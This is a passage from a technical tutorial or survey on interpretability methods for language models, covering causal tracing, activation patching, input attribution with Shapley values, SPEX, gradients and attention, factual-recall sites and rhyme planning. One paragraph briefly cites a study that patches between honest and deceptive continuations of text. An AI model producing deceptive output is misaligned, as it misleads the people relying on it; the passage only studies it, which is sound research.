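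Meng and colleagues, by contrast, state that causal tracing is "robust under different noise configurations". They tried noise from a uniform distribution, noise with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings, and noise on one extra token after the subject. The effects were smaller in each case, but the last token of the subject still stood out. These results are compatible with Zhang and Nanda's because every variant puts random vectors into the prompt. The variants show that the pattern doesn't depend on the exact noise used, but not that it would hold if real words replaced the noise. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the tracing with the original settings and found the pattern less stable than reported and absent for many individual facts.

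Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible, and noise when no comparable word exists or the tokens won't line up. They call their evidence for the off-distribution explanation tentative, and they tested no model above 6 billion parameters. Still, the breakdown they found in the name task is a good reason to prefer swaps. A result from noise alone needs a second test with real words.

### Which words to replace

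Which words a researcher changes can matter as much as what replaces them. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", they detected most of the S-inhibition heads but missed at least two of the three name movers, whatever the score or type of corruption. When they instead changed the first two names to random ones and kept the second "John", nearly every combination of score and corruption detected all three name movers, but none detected any S-inhibition heads.

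The circuit explains why. With the first two names changed, the prompt might read "When Alice and Bob went to the office, John gave a book to". Restoring a name mover's clean output adds "Mary" directly to the prediction. Restoring an S-inhibition head can't do this, because it only redirects the name movers' attention, and the prompt no longer contains "Mary" for them to copy. When only the second "John" changes, both original names are still in the prompt, so redirecting attention can restore the prediction of "Mary".

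Running only one of these experiments would have revealed half of the circuit. When more than one word in the prompt matters, Zhang and Nanda advise trying several choices of words to replace.

### Lining up the tokens

A swapped prompt has to line up with the original token by token. If the new landmark's name is one token longer, everything after it moves one place to the right, and the state saved at "in" ends up at "is". Zhang and Nanda chose pairs of equal length under GPT-2's tokenizer. Models split words differently, so a pair that lines up in one model may not in another.

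*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) applies patching to longer texts, using pairs of prompts that can differ in length. The researchers feed the model the same fixed response after each prompt and count positions from the start of that response, so they can patch anywhere in it. Patching two chosen sets of tokens together recovered 16.2% of the change in the output distribution in Gemma-4-E4B-it and 19.3% in a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

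*The Point of No Return* (2026) patches between honest and deceptive continuations of the same text, which have no shared response from which to count positions. If the honest sentence is shorter than the deceptive one, the paper adds more honest sentences until there are enough tokens, then patches them in token by token, in order. The lengths then match, but the fifth word of one sentence may not play the same role as the fifth word of the other, so an effect from the whole span is easier to interpret than an effect from any one position.

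### Setting the noise level

Noise avoids the alignment problem because the text stays the same, but the researcher has to choose how strong to make it. Noise that is too weak leaves little damage to repair, as Meng and colleagues found when they used one standard deviation instead of three, and noise that is too strong may damage abilities unrelated to the fact. The strength also has to suit the model. For GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, the team reset the noise to match the size of those models' embeddings.

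Setting the noise to three standard deviations has become a convention. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, used it on Qwen3-30B and Mixtral, and kept only facts with single-token answers for which the noise lowered the score enough. To find 256 usable facts for each model, they went through 390 for Qwen3 and 581 for Mixtral. Their results therefore describe facts that noise disrupts easily, and the two models' sets of facts differ. They list drawing the noise only once per fact as a limitation. They also varied its strength at the layers they had already chosen, and saw the same overall pattern.

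A single draw of noise can disrupt the input unusually little or unusually much, so averaging over several draws is safer. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models evaluate sources, averaged over ten. In some conditions the noise hardly changed the answer, which can inflate normalised scores, so the study capped the most extreme 5% at each end.

Researchers can also measure whether an intervention has pushed the model off-distribution. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the direction and length of altered internal states in Gemma 3 with those of normal ones. The altered states were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the originals, about the range found between ordinary prompts. Patching at one token recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching at the next token, used as a control, recovered −1.4%, even though the states there were just as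 close to normal. If patching had merely disrupted the model, the two positions should have given similar results.

### When the model recovers from the damage

Besides breaking too much, a replacement can appear to do nothing. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how models reach right answers from damaged prompts. They trained two small transformers without MLPs, one with 4 layers and one with 10, entirely on intact number sequences such as 46, 47, 49, 52. Then they replaced between 10% and 90% of the numbers with zeros or other wrong values, always keeping the last one. With a tenth of the numbers set to zero, the 10-layer model still predicted the next number correctly 94.9% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 67.0% at three tenths and 22.6% at half.

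Garg and Beck also tested five models trained on ordinary text: Gemma 3 1B, OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. The tasks were science questions, commonsense questions and reading comprehension. The researchers deleted words, replaced them with function words such as "the" and "of", shuffled the letters inside words, or inserted irrelevant sentences. They left the answer choices unchanged, along with the answers in the reading passages. With half its content gone, one science question began "an wants to warm or a the by rubbing them". Deleting words and replacing them with function words did the most damage, and inserting irrelevant sentences did the least.

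Garg and Beck restored clean states during the corrupted run to see where the corruption mattered, either at the positions they had changed or at the ones they had left alone. For the five larger models, they did this only with function words and misspellings, and only where both versions of the input had the same number of tokens, because deletions and extra sentences would have misaligned the positions.

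In the first layer of the 10-layer model, restoring a changed position moved the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an unchanged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring an unchanged position had the larger effect, and restoring a changed one had almost none. In the late layers, nearly all of the effect came from restoring the final position. Any transformer will show some shift like this because the prediction comes from the final position, but the reversal remained when Garg and Beck left that position out. The five larger models followed the same pattern at varying depths.

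These figures give the absolute change in the logit, averaged over positions. They show where the differences between the two runs still matter, but don't distinguish harmful changes from helpful ones. Comparing the model's state at the final position with the clean state measures recovery more directly. The cosine similarity between them stayed at about 0.95 when the 10-layer model answered correctly despite the damage, but dropped to about 0.40 by the last layer when the model failed.

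In input abstraction, an unchanged output doesn't prove that the replaced token played no part, though this inference goes beyond what Garg and Beck tested. The model may have used the token in the clean run and worked out its content from the surrounding text in the corrupted one. In Garg and Beck's number sequences, replacing half of the earlier numbers together ruins most answers. But a researcher who replaced them one at a time would probably see the right answer nearly every time, and might conclude that none of them mattered.

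Replacing related words together leaves the model less context for inferring the originals. Swapping in text that points to a different answer is a harder test than leaving a blank, because the model has to overcome conflicting information as well as fill a gap. It also helps to look at the logit difference, which can fall a long way before the top answer changes.

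## Scoring which input tokens matter

A prompt can contain thousands of tokens, so it helps to know which ones the answer depends on before tracing it through the model. The most direct method is leave-one-out scoring, which takes the output score with the full prompt and subtracts the score with one token removed or replaced. Madsen and colleagues used this subtraction for Steerling-8B, but it can be applied to any model. The result is positive if the token supported the answer and negative if it worked against it.

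A prompt of n tokens takes n + 1 runs, so a 2,000-token document takes 2,001. Removing whole sentences might cut this to about a hundred, but it can't show which words in a sentence mattered. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes two other shortcuts, both faster but less accurate. One removes large groups of sentences first, then tests the sentences within only the most influential groups. The other uses a smaller model in place of the large one.

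### When a prompt states a fact twice

Take the prompt "The meeting is on Tuesday. Bring a laptop. Don't forget, Tuesday! The meeting is on". Suppose an invented model gives these logit differences between "Tuesday" and "Monday":

| Mentions of "Tuesday" kept | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Both | 4 |
| First only | 4 |
| Second only | 4 |
| Neither | 0 |

Leave-one-out scoring gives each mention 4 − 4 = 0, even though removing both takes the model from favouring "Tuesday" by about 55 to 1 to having no preference. Grouping the sentences doesn't help if the two mentions fall into different groups, because each group then scores zero and the search may discard both.

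Shapley values avoid this problem. Lloyd Shapley devised them in the 1950s to divide a payoff among the players in a game. Applied to a prompt, the method starts with an empty prompt and adds the tokens one at a time. A token's value is the change in score when it is added, averaged over every possible order. In the example, whichever mention is added first raises the score by 4 and the other raises it by 0, so each gets an average of 2. The two values sum to 4, the full effect.

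Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of the tokens. There are over a million subsets of 20 tokens, so in practice researchers sample. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, describe a common way to do this, following an earlier method called ContextCite:

1. Remove each source (a token, sentence or passage) with probability 1/2, and repeat this to get between 32 and 256 altered prompts.
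2. Run the model on each altered prompt and record p, the probability it gives to its original response, as ln(p/(1 − p)).
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts this number from which sources were present. Each source's weight is its score.

The fitting method, called the lasso, sets most weights to exactly zero, so if only a few sources matter, it can work with fewer runs than there are sources.

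A linear formula can't describe the repeated fact exactly, however. Let a and b be 1 when the first and second mentions are present and 0 otherwise. The best linear fit to the four rows of the table is 1 + 2a + 2b, which predicts 5, 3, 3 and 1 instead of 4, 4, 4 and 0. Researchers measure such a fit by its faithfulness, or R²: 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations from the mean. Here it is 1 − 4/12, or 0.67. Adding one term gives a perfect fit:

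score = 4a + 4b − 4ab

The last term is an interaction, an effect of the pair rather than of either mention alone. It is negative because the two mentions are redundant, so together they add less than the sum of their separate effects.

### Finding interactions in long prompts

Interactions can also be positive. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review that contains "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately label both "never" and "fails" as positive, although the praise comes from the two words together.

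Checking every combination soon becomes impossible. A prompt with 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. SPEX (short for Spectral Explainer) avoids this by assuming that only a few combinations matter and that each involves only a few inputs. It writes the score for any set S of kept inputs as a sum over groups T:

f(S) = sum over T of (−1)^(number of inputs in both S and T) × F(T)

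Each coefficient F(T) is added if S contains an even number of the members of group T, and subtracted if the number is odd. For the repeated fact, F is 3 for the empty group and −1 for each mention alone and for the pair. The Shapley value of token i is −2 times the sum of F(T)/|T| over all groups of odd size that contain i, where |T| is the size of the group. This gives −2 × (−1) = 2 for each mention, as before.

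To find the large coefficients, Kang and colleagues choose the removal patterns so that each measurement mixes many coefficients together. Because few coefficients are large, many of these mixtures contain only one large one. Shifting the pattern flips that coefficient's sign in a sequence that identifies its inputs, and an algorithm for correcting errors in noisy messages decodes the sequence. With 100 inputs, this takes about 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the input length, so 1,000 inputs need about 30,000 at the same settings.

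The team tested SPEX on film reviews and two sets of reading questions, using 10,000 random removals per example that were held out from fitting. SPEX predicted the model's output up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score inputs separately. In one 128-sentence example, the most important three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out, the annotators marked only which text was necessary, not how its parts combine.

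A better test came from a version of the trolley problem, a puzzle about whether to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people. Kang and colleagues changed the puzzle so that the trolley was already heading away from the people, then asked whether "You should not pull the lever" was true or false. GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found an interaction between four words: "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley". Butler, Kang and colleagues later reported in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) that replacing "trolley" with words such as "tram" made little difference, while replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. So the words mattered together, at least in this prompt.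 Replacing four other words would show how much of the improvement was specific to this group.

Tens of thousands of runs are still too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number about tenfold by using a second regularity. In the paper's samples, when a group of inputs had a large coefficient, the smaller groups made by leaving out one member did too more than 80% of the time. Decision trees learn this kind of structure well, so ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked prompts, fits a set of trees to the results and extracts the interactions from the trees. Across four datasets it was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the lasso, which stopped improving as the number of runs grew. The tests used between 2 and 8 times n × log₂(n) runs for n inputs, or roughly 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 inputs. The trees do less well when a large group matters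 but its subsets don't, and a list of interactions is harder to read than a list of words.

### Estimates from gradients

Gradients require far less computation. After an ordinary run, a single backward pass (the procedure that training uses to adjust a model's parameters) can calculate how a tiny change to each token's embedding would change the output.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, define the influence of token t as

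influence(t) = ‖vᵀJ(t)‖, where J(t) = ∂y/∂x(t)

x(t) is the token's embedding, and y is the final vector at the last position, from which the model computes its logits. The Jacobian, J(t), is the matrix of rates at which each number in y changes with each number in x(t). The direction v represents the aspect of the output to explain, and the bars denote a vector's length. If the embedding changes by a small amount δ, y moves by about J(t)δ, and its movement along v is vᵀJ(t)δ. Among all changes of length ε, the largest movement along v is ε‖vᵀJ(t)‖, so the formula measures how sensitive that aspect of the output is to the token. Computing the full matrix would take hundreds or thousands of backward passes, but vᵀJ(t) takes only one because it is the gradient of a single number, vᵀy, with v held fixed.

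The three variants differ only in v:

- Semantic Scope uses the target token's row in the output matrix, so vᵀy is that token's logit. (Subtracting a wrong answer's row from it would give the logit difference.)
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to y alters the whole probability distribution most, as measured by KL divergence. This is the leading eigenvector of Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where W is the output matrix and p the list of probabilities.
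- Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself. Lengthening y widens every gap between logits in proportion, which makes the model more confident.

Liu and colleagues tested the scores by replacing the highest-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measuring how much the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They used 1,000 English passages whose last word depends on distant context and 1,000 German-to-English translations. The table gives the combined fall for their three larger models, with the passages first and the translations second. A larger fall is better.

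| Method | LLaMA-3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma-3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.23 / 0.19 | 0.29 / 0.20 | 0.29 / 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.58 | 1.39 / 1.11 | 1.43 / 1.20 |
| Input × gradient | 1.12 / 0.77 | 1.39 / 1.11 | 1.70 / 1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.16 / 0.78 | 1.34 / 1.01 | 1.78 / 1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.17 / 0.76 | 1.55 / 1.20 | 1.78 / 0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.17 / 0.80 | 1.41 / 1.15 | 1.81 / 1.20 |

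All the gradient methods are far better than chance, and Fisher Scope is the most consistent. It never uses the target token, yet it does well on a test that measures only that token's probability. The advantage over input × gradient, an older method that multiplies the gradient by the embedding, is often small, and on Qwen2.5 the older method beats Semantic Scope.

Integrated gradients is meant to improve on a single gradient by averaging gradients along a path from an all-zero prompt to the real one. Near the start of this path, the input is unlike any training data. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients there were large and fell mostly on the earliest tokens, which many heads attend to regardless of the text. These gradients outweighed the useful part of the average. Averaging also took about 100 times as much computation. In one example, the backward pass for Jacobian Scopes took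 0.027 seconds, after a forward pass of 0.069 seconds.

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the input, much smaller than removing a word. Gradients can miss a repeated fact, just as leave-one-out scoring does. In the Tuesday example, slightly changing either mention may have no effect while the other is intact. The influence score is a length, so it is never negative and doesn't show whether a token helped or hurt the answer.

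### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights take even less computation, because the model computes them anyway. They show how much each head draws from each earlier position, which can make them look like an explanation, but they don't show what information the head draws or whether later layers use it. Above the first layer, the vector at a position may also contain information from other tokens, so a head that attends to "downtown" may be using information that came from "Space Needle".

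In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated poorly with gradients and could often be changed substantially with little effect on the output. Serrano and Smith (2019) found that the weights helped predict the effect of setting them to zero, but that gradients predicted it better. In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that Jain and Wallace's conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation.

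Cohen-Wang and colleagues ask something narrower: can attention weights predict what happens when a researcher removes part of the prompt? Averaging the weights over all heads works for some models and fails badly for others. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the distances of a player's field goals. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to the three distances in the text, while two others attended to apparently irrelevant words. The team therefore gave each head its own coefficient:

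score(i) = sum over layers l and heads h of θ(l,h) × attention(l,h,i)

Here attention(l,h,i) is the head's total attention to source i, averaged over the tokens of the response. The method, called AT2, learns the coefficients θ once for each model. It removes random parts of many prompts and adjusts θ until the scores predict their effects. Training took 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 runs. Running 32 removals for every new prompt would exceed that total after about 2,000 prompts.

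The evaluation measured the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the five highest-scoring sources, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals. On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate linear formula to each prompt using the results of many removals, and better than gradients or average attention. Once trained, AT2 took less than half the time of a single forward pass. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well on a specific task as those learned from the task itself.

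This result weakens the case for dismissing attention weights altogether, since the right combination of heads carries information about influence. But it doesn't justify reading an attention map as an explanation, because the evidence comes from the removals, and without them nobody would know which heads to trust. The removals also worked by blocking attention to the sources, which may favour a predictor built from attention. Because AT2 adds up separate scores, it can't represent interactions, so it can at best split the credit for a repeated fact.

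A model can also learn to predict in words how removing part of the input would change the output. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained models to say whether and how Qwen3-8B's answer would change without it. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a trained Llama-3.1-8B and 8.9% for Qwen3-8B without the training.

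### A test with a known decisive example

Most of these tests compare one set of removals with another. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses prompts where the part that should matter is known in advance. Each prompt gives examples of a rule for the model to apply. In one task, "a a" becomes "a a a a", which fits both "add two letters" and "double the letters". Only one example in the prompt, such as three letters becoming five, shows which rule is correct. A good method should rank that example first, or at least in the top two, since the model has to compare it with another.

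The team trained six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on six tasks and wrote 360 questions for each task, counting only those the models answered correctly. Leave-one-out scoring, which removes one example at a time, worked best overall but still often missed the decisive example because the models had default rules. In a task where the rule was either "give the third letter" or "give the odd one out", Gemma-2-2B without the decisive example was right 98% of the time when the first rule applied and 0.5% of the time when the second did. Removing the example therefore changed little for about half the questions, and leave-one-out scoring ranked it first only 56% of the time. On the letter-adding task, where the default was weaker, it ranked the decisive example first 92.2% of the time.

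Some of these misses may not be errors. If the model would have followed the same rule without the example, a score near zero for that example may be correct. The team also measured changes in probability, which can be small despite a large change in logits when the model is nearly certain.

Among the methods that need less compute, the length of the gradient alone usually beat both input × gradient and integrated gradients. Summing attention weights without learned coefficients mostly failed. No method worked well on three of the tasks. Gradient methods also tended to do worse on larger models, so a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one.

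Results were even worse when a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Leave-one-out scoring ranked the decisive example in the top two only 17.4% of the time, below the 20% expected by chance, and the gradient's length did so 37.6% of the time. Leave-one-out scoring assigned 82.1% of the total influence to the written reasoning. This is probably the repeated-fact problem again, since the model can answer without the example once the reasoning contains the rule or the answer. To measure the example's full effect, a researcher would have to remove it before the model writes its reasoning.

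### Where the token was used

These scores don't show where in the model a token had its effect. Suppose "Needle" gets a high score in "The Space Needle is in downtown". The model may have retrieved "Seattle" at the word "Needle" and passed the city to the last position. Or it may have passed the landmark's name to the last position and retrieved the city there. Removing "Needle" would make the answer wrong either way, and the token scores could be identical, so distinguishing the two requires tracing.

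## Tracing an answer through layers and token positions

A full trace repeats the patched run for every position and layer, and records the results in a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Once the researcher has chosen the prompts, the score and the corruption, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt. Save the vector at every position after every layer, and record the score.
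2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the score.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again with the clean vector restored at one position and layer, and record the score.
4. Repeat step 3 for every other position and layer, then subtract the corrupted score from each result to fill the grid.
5. Do the same for many prompts and average the grids.

Because prompts differ in length, Meng and colleagues average over positions with the same role rather than the same token number. For example, the last token of every subject goes in one group, and the last token of every prompt goes in another.

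GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a prompt of 11 tokens gives a grid of 48 × 11 = 528 cells. The trace takes 530 runs, including the clean and corrupted ones. With ten draws of noise per prompt, it takes 1 + 10 + 5,280 = 5,291 runs, and 1,000 prompts of this length take about 5.3 million. Software can process many runs at once and skip some of the work. Positions before the first changed token can be skipped because they always score zero, and a patched run can start at the patched layer because nothing below it has changed.

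Tracing a long prompt still takes a lot of computation. For a model with 80 layers and a prompt of 2,000 tokens, patching each layer at each position would take 160,000 runs. Scoring the input tokens first can narrow the search, but it may miss positions that carry information even though their own tokens hardly matter, such as a line break.

### Reading one grid

After "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", GPT-2 XL gives "Paris" a probability of about 0.93. Adding noise to the word "Eiffel" reduces this to about 0.1. Restoring clean vectors one at a time then recovers the answer in two areas of the grid. Meng and colleagues call these the early site, at the last token of "Eiffel" in roughly layers 10 to 20, and the late site, at the final token "of" from about layer 30 upwards.

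Restoring a vector can help only if it contains something the corrupted run lacks and the layers above can still use it. At layer 10, the vector at "of" contains little about the landmark in either run, so restoring it does almost nothing. At layer 40, the clean vector at "Eiffel" contains plenty of information about the landmark, but attention has already copied the corrupted version to the final position. The effect of restoration therefore fades at "Eiffel" as it grows at "of", and the layers where this happens are roughly those where attention moves the information from "Eiffel" to "of".

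The late site extends to the top of the model, though some layers above 30 may contribute nothing to the answer. The residual stream keeps whatever earlier layers added, so a vector that contains "Paris" at layer 32 will normally still contain it at layer 45. Where the effect starts is therefore more informative than how far it extends.

The early site in this grid is at the last token with noise, not at "Tower", the last token of the landmark's name. If the researcher corrupts the whole name, these are the same token, so the researcher can't tell from the trace whether the site is there because the noise ends there or because the name does. For this reason, Meng and colleagues also tried adding noise to the token after the subject.

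### The two sites across 1,000 facts

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points, the fall from 27.0% to 8.47% described earlier. Restoring one vector at the subject's last token, at layer 15 (the sixteenth layer, since numbering starts at zero), recovered 8.7 points, or 47% of that fall. The paper's appendix instead gives the restored probability as 15.0%, which would be an effect of only 6.5 points.

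The discovery was the early site, where a single vector in the middle of the prompt and a third of the way up the model repaired nearly half the damage. The late site was expected, since the model makes its prediction there.

To find out which components had put the information there, the team restored the outputs of MLPs and attention blocks separately. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs raised the answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, while restoring attention outputs raised it by only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the final token, where its effect peaked around layer 32. Restoring it there raised the probability by about 8 points, to 16.5%.

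From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also suggested that any of these MLPs could store any given fact, with the choice of middle layer being largely arbitrary.

Some prompts don't fit the averages. When the model names the company behind "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is "Windows", and for the location of "Mitsubishi Electric" it is "Mitsubishi". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it is "Madame", which suggests that the answer was a guess based on the French title rather than recalled information about her. In other prompts, no token in the subject's name stood out. An explanation of a single output should therefore rest on a trace of that prompt, not on the average.

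### Windows of adjacent layers

The figures of 6.6 and 1.6 points are for groups of ten layers, and restoring several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of restoring each one alone. Zhang and Nanda compared the two for MLP outputs at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL. They corrupted the input with noise and used probability as the score, as in the original work. The highest effect in the middle layers was 1.40 times the sum of the single-layer effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15.

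Part of the gap may come from measuring effects as probabilities. Suppose the corrupted run gives the answer a probability of 0.10, and restoring any of five MLPs raises the answer's logit by 0.4. Restoring one raises the probability to about 0.14, so the five separate effects add up to 0.21. Restoring all five raises the logit by 2 and the probability to 0.45. This effect of 0.35 is about 1.7 times the sum, even though the layers in this example don't interact.

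But this can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda usually found a gap of at least 20% with the logit difference too. They suggest that restoring a whole window, unlike restoring a single layer, stops corrupted information from entering partway through. They also suggest that the layers may carry out one step of the computation together, in which case restoring any single layer couldn't repair it.

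Windows also blur the location of an effect. If only one layer mattered, every window that included it would show an effect, so a ten-layer window would spread that layer's effect across ten columns. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and using windows only when the individual effects are small. They also disregard the large effects in GPT-2's first three layers, because the first MLP strongly affects the output on any task.

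### Freezing the MLPs

In another test of the MLPs' role, Meng and colleagues restored only one vector at a time. They saved the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in the corrupted run. Then they restored a clean vector at that token, as in an ordinary trace, but held the MLP outputs there at the saved values. The restored vector could still affect the answer through attention, but not by changing those MLP outputs.

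Restoring a clean vector no longer had much effect in the lowest layers, but it had nearly the same effect as before in higher layers. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no similar difference between low and high layers.

Their account predicts this result. In the early layers, the vector at "Needle" identifies the landmark, but the MLPs haven't yet added "Seattle". If they keep producing corrupted outputs, identifying the landmark is not enough to produce the answer. In later layers, the clean vector already includes what the MLPs added, so freezing the remaining ones has little effect. The team located the change at about layer 18 and later edited facts there, though a trace doesn't by itself establish the best layer to edit.

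### Factual recall in newer models

Meng and colleagues found similar early sites in other GPT models, including the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the noise trace on 17 models, testing each on 100 facts it could complete. In the GPT and Llama models, early MLPs at the subject's last token generally had the largest effects. In the Qwen models, early attention blocks also had large effects, sometimes larger than those of the MLPs.

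Among DeepSeek's distilled models, those based on Qwen showed the attention effect, but the one based on Llama did not. The difference therefore seems to come from the base model and persist through later training.

The researchers then combined restoring with freezing, as Meng and colleagues had done. They froze the layers where each type of effect was most concentrated, and measured how much of the restoration effect disappeared:

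| Model | Attention frozen | MLPs frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

The two tests give conflicting results for the Qwen-based models. Restoring early attention outputs helps a lot, but freezing them does almost no harm. Choe and colleagues think information bypasses a frozen attention layer, so they tried a harsher test. They set the outputs to zero in five consecutive layers and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Blocking early attention this way substantially reduced the count in the Qwen-based models they highlight, and they conclude that these models store many facts in early attention layers.

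That conclusion may be too strong. Early attention could be combining the tokens of a name, such as "Space" and "Needle", so that the MLPs can look up the landmark. Restoring the attention output would then help and blocking it would hurt, even if the MLPs stored the facts. Freezing attention after restoring a vector that already combined the tokens would do little, which matches the table.

The results also varied within families. Blocking early attention caused a clear drop in Llama-3.2-3B, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results. Researchers should run the trace on a new model before assuming that its middle MLPs recall facts.

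### When the information reaches the final token

The depth at which information moves to the final token also depends on the prompt. A small experiment on GPT-2 XL compared about 40 prompts of three kinds. Some needed only a memorised string, such as ".co." followed by "uk". Others were common English phrases, such as "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia". The rest needed a fact, such as the capital of Wales.

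The experiment added noise to one token in each prompt. The effect moved from the noised token to the final token around layers 7 to 13 for the memorised strings, 15 to 22 for the English phrases, and 25 to 35 for the facts. The last range includes layer 32, where Meng and colleagues found the peak for attention at the final token.

One explanation is that the model builds up a richer representation of the subject over many layers, and that facts need more of this processing than familiar strings do. But the groups also differed in other ways: the memorised strings were easier for the model, and the factual prompts had more words between the noised token and the end, though spot checks suggested that this distance made little difference. The noise was also about five times as strong as in Meng and colleagues' work, so the exact layers might shift under a different corruption.

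### Tracing a planned rhyme

Tracing can also test whether a model prepares for a word several tokens before writing it. For example, if the first line of a rhyming couplet ends "She felt a sudden sense of fright," the second line needs to end with a word like "night". If the model selects a rhyme before it starts the second line, the line break is a natural place to store it.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested this in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They ran each model on a matching prompt that ended in "fear", copied vectors from that run into the "fright" run, and counted how often the new second line rhymed with "fear". This is a breaking test rather than a restoring one. They used five pairs of prompts and sampled 20 second lines for each, or 100 lines per test.

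The table gives the share of lines that switched to the other rhyme in Qwen3, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The first two result columns come from replacing the vectors in all layers at once, and the last comes from replacing them only in the layer with the largest effect.

| Qwen3 size | Last word, all layers | Line break, all layers | Last word, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1% (0–5) | 7% (3–14) | – |
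| 1.7B | 15% (9–23) | 2% (1–7) | – |
| 4B | 42% (33–52) | 7% (3–14) | 48% (25–72) |
| 8B | 53% (43–62) | 2% (1–7) | 54% (35–72) |
| 14B | 63% (53–72) | 7% (3–14) | 73% (46–97) |
| 32B | 76% (67–83) | 1% (0–5) | 74% (55–93) |

The rate at the last word rises with model size, but this is not evidence of planning. Replacing a word's vectors in every layer is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt, so the rise may mostly reflect larger models being better at rhyming. The line break is the better test of planning, and the rate there stays between 1% and 7%, with no trend across model sizes.

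The intervals in the last column are much wider because Ma and Rui calculated them differently. For the first two columns, they treated the 100 lines as independent, but the lines come from only five pairs of prompts, and lines from the same pair tend to give similar results. For the last column, they allowed for this by resampling whole pairs, which makes the interval for the 32B model 38 points wide instead of 16. The wider intervals are more realistic, and they overlap between neighbouring sizes, so the step from 14B to 32B could be chance. The difference between the last word and the line break is far too large to be chance.

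Replacing the vector at the line break had a clear effect only in Gemma-3-27B. In that model, replacing the last word's vector worked well in the early layers but much less well after about layer 30, just as replacing the line-break vector began to work. The line-break replacement worked best at layer 33, where it switched the rhyme in 63% of lines (48–78). Llama-3.1-70B is much larger but showed no such shift, so size alone doesn't explain it.

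As a control, Ma and Rui replaced the last word's vector with zeros or with a vector from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Almost none of the resulting lines rhymed with the other word, so disruption alone doesn't explain the switch. They also trained probes to predict the rhyme from the vector at the line break. The probes worked well in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, although patching that vector had almost no effect. Instead of using the rhyme information in that vector, the models seem to have relied on the original word, which was still available through attention.

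Results from other methods partly agree. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) replaced the MLPs in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters with more interpretable approximations, then followed the features that led to each output. The models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line to fit it. *What's the plan?* (2026) added a vector that pushes the model towards a family of rhymes. This worked at the line break in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Ma and Rui found no effect at the line break in the larger Gemma-3-12B, so the Gemma generations may differ, or the interventions may detect different things.

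### Patching from a chain of thought

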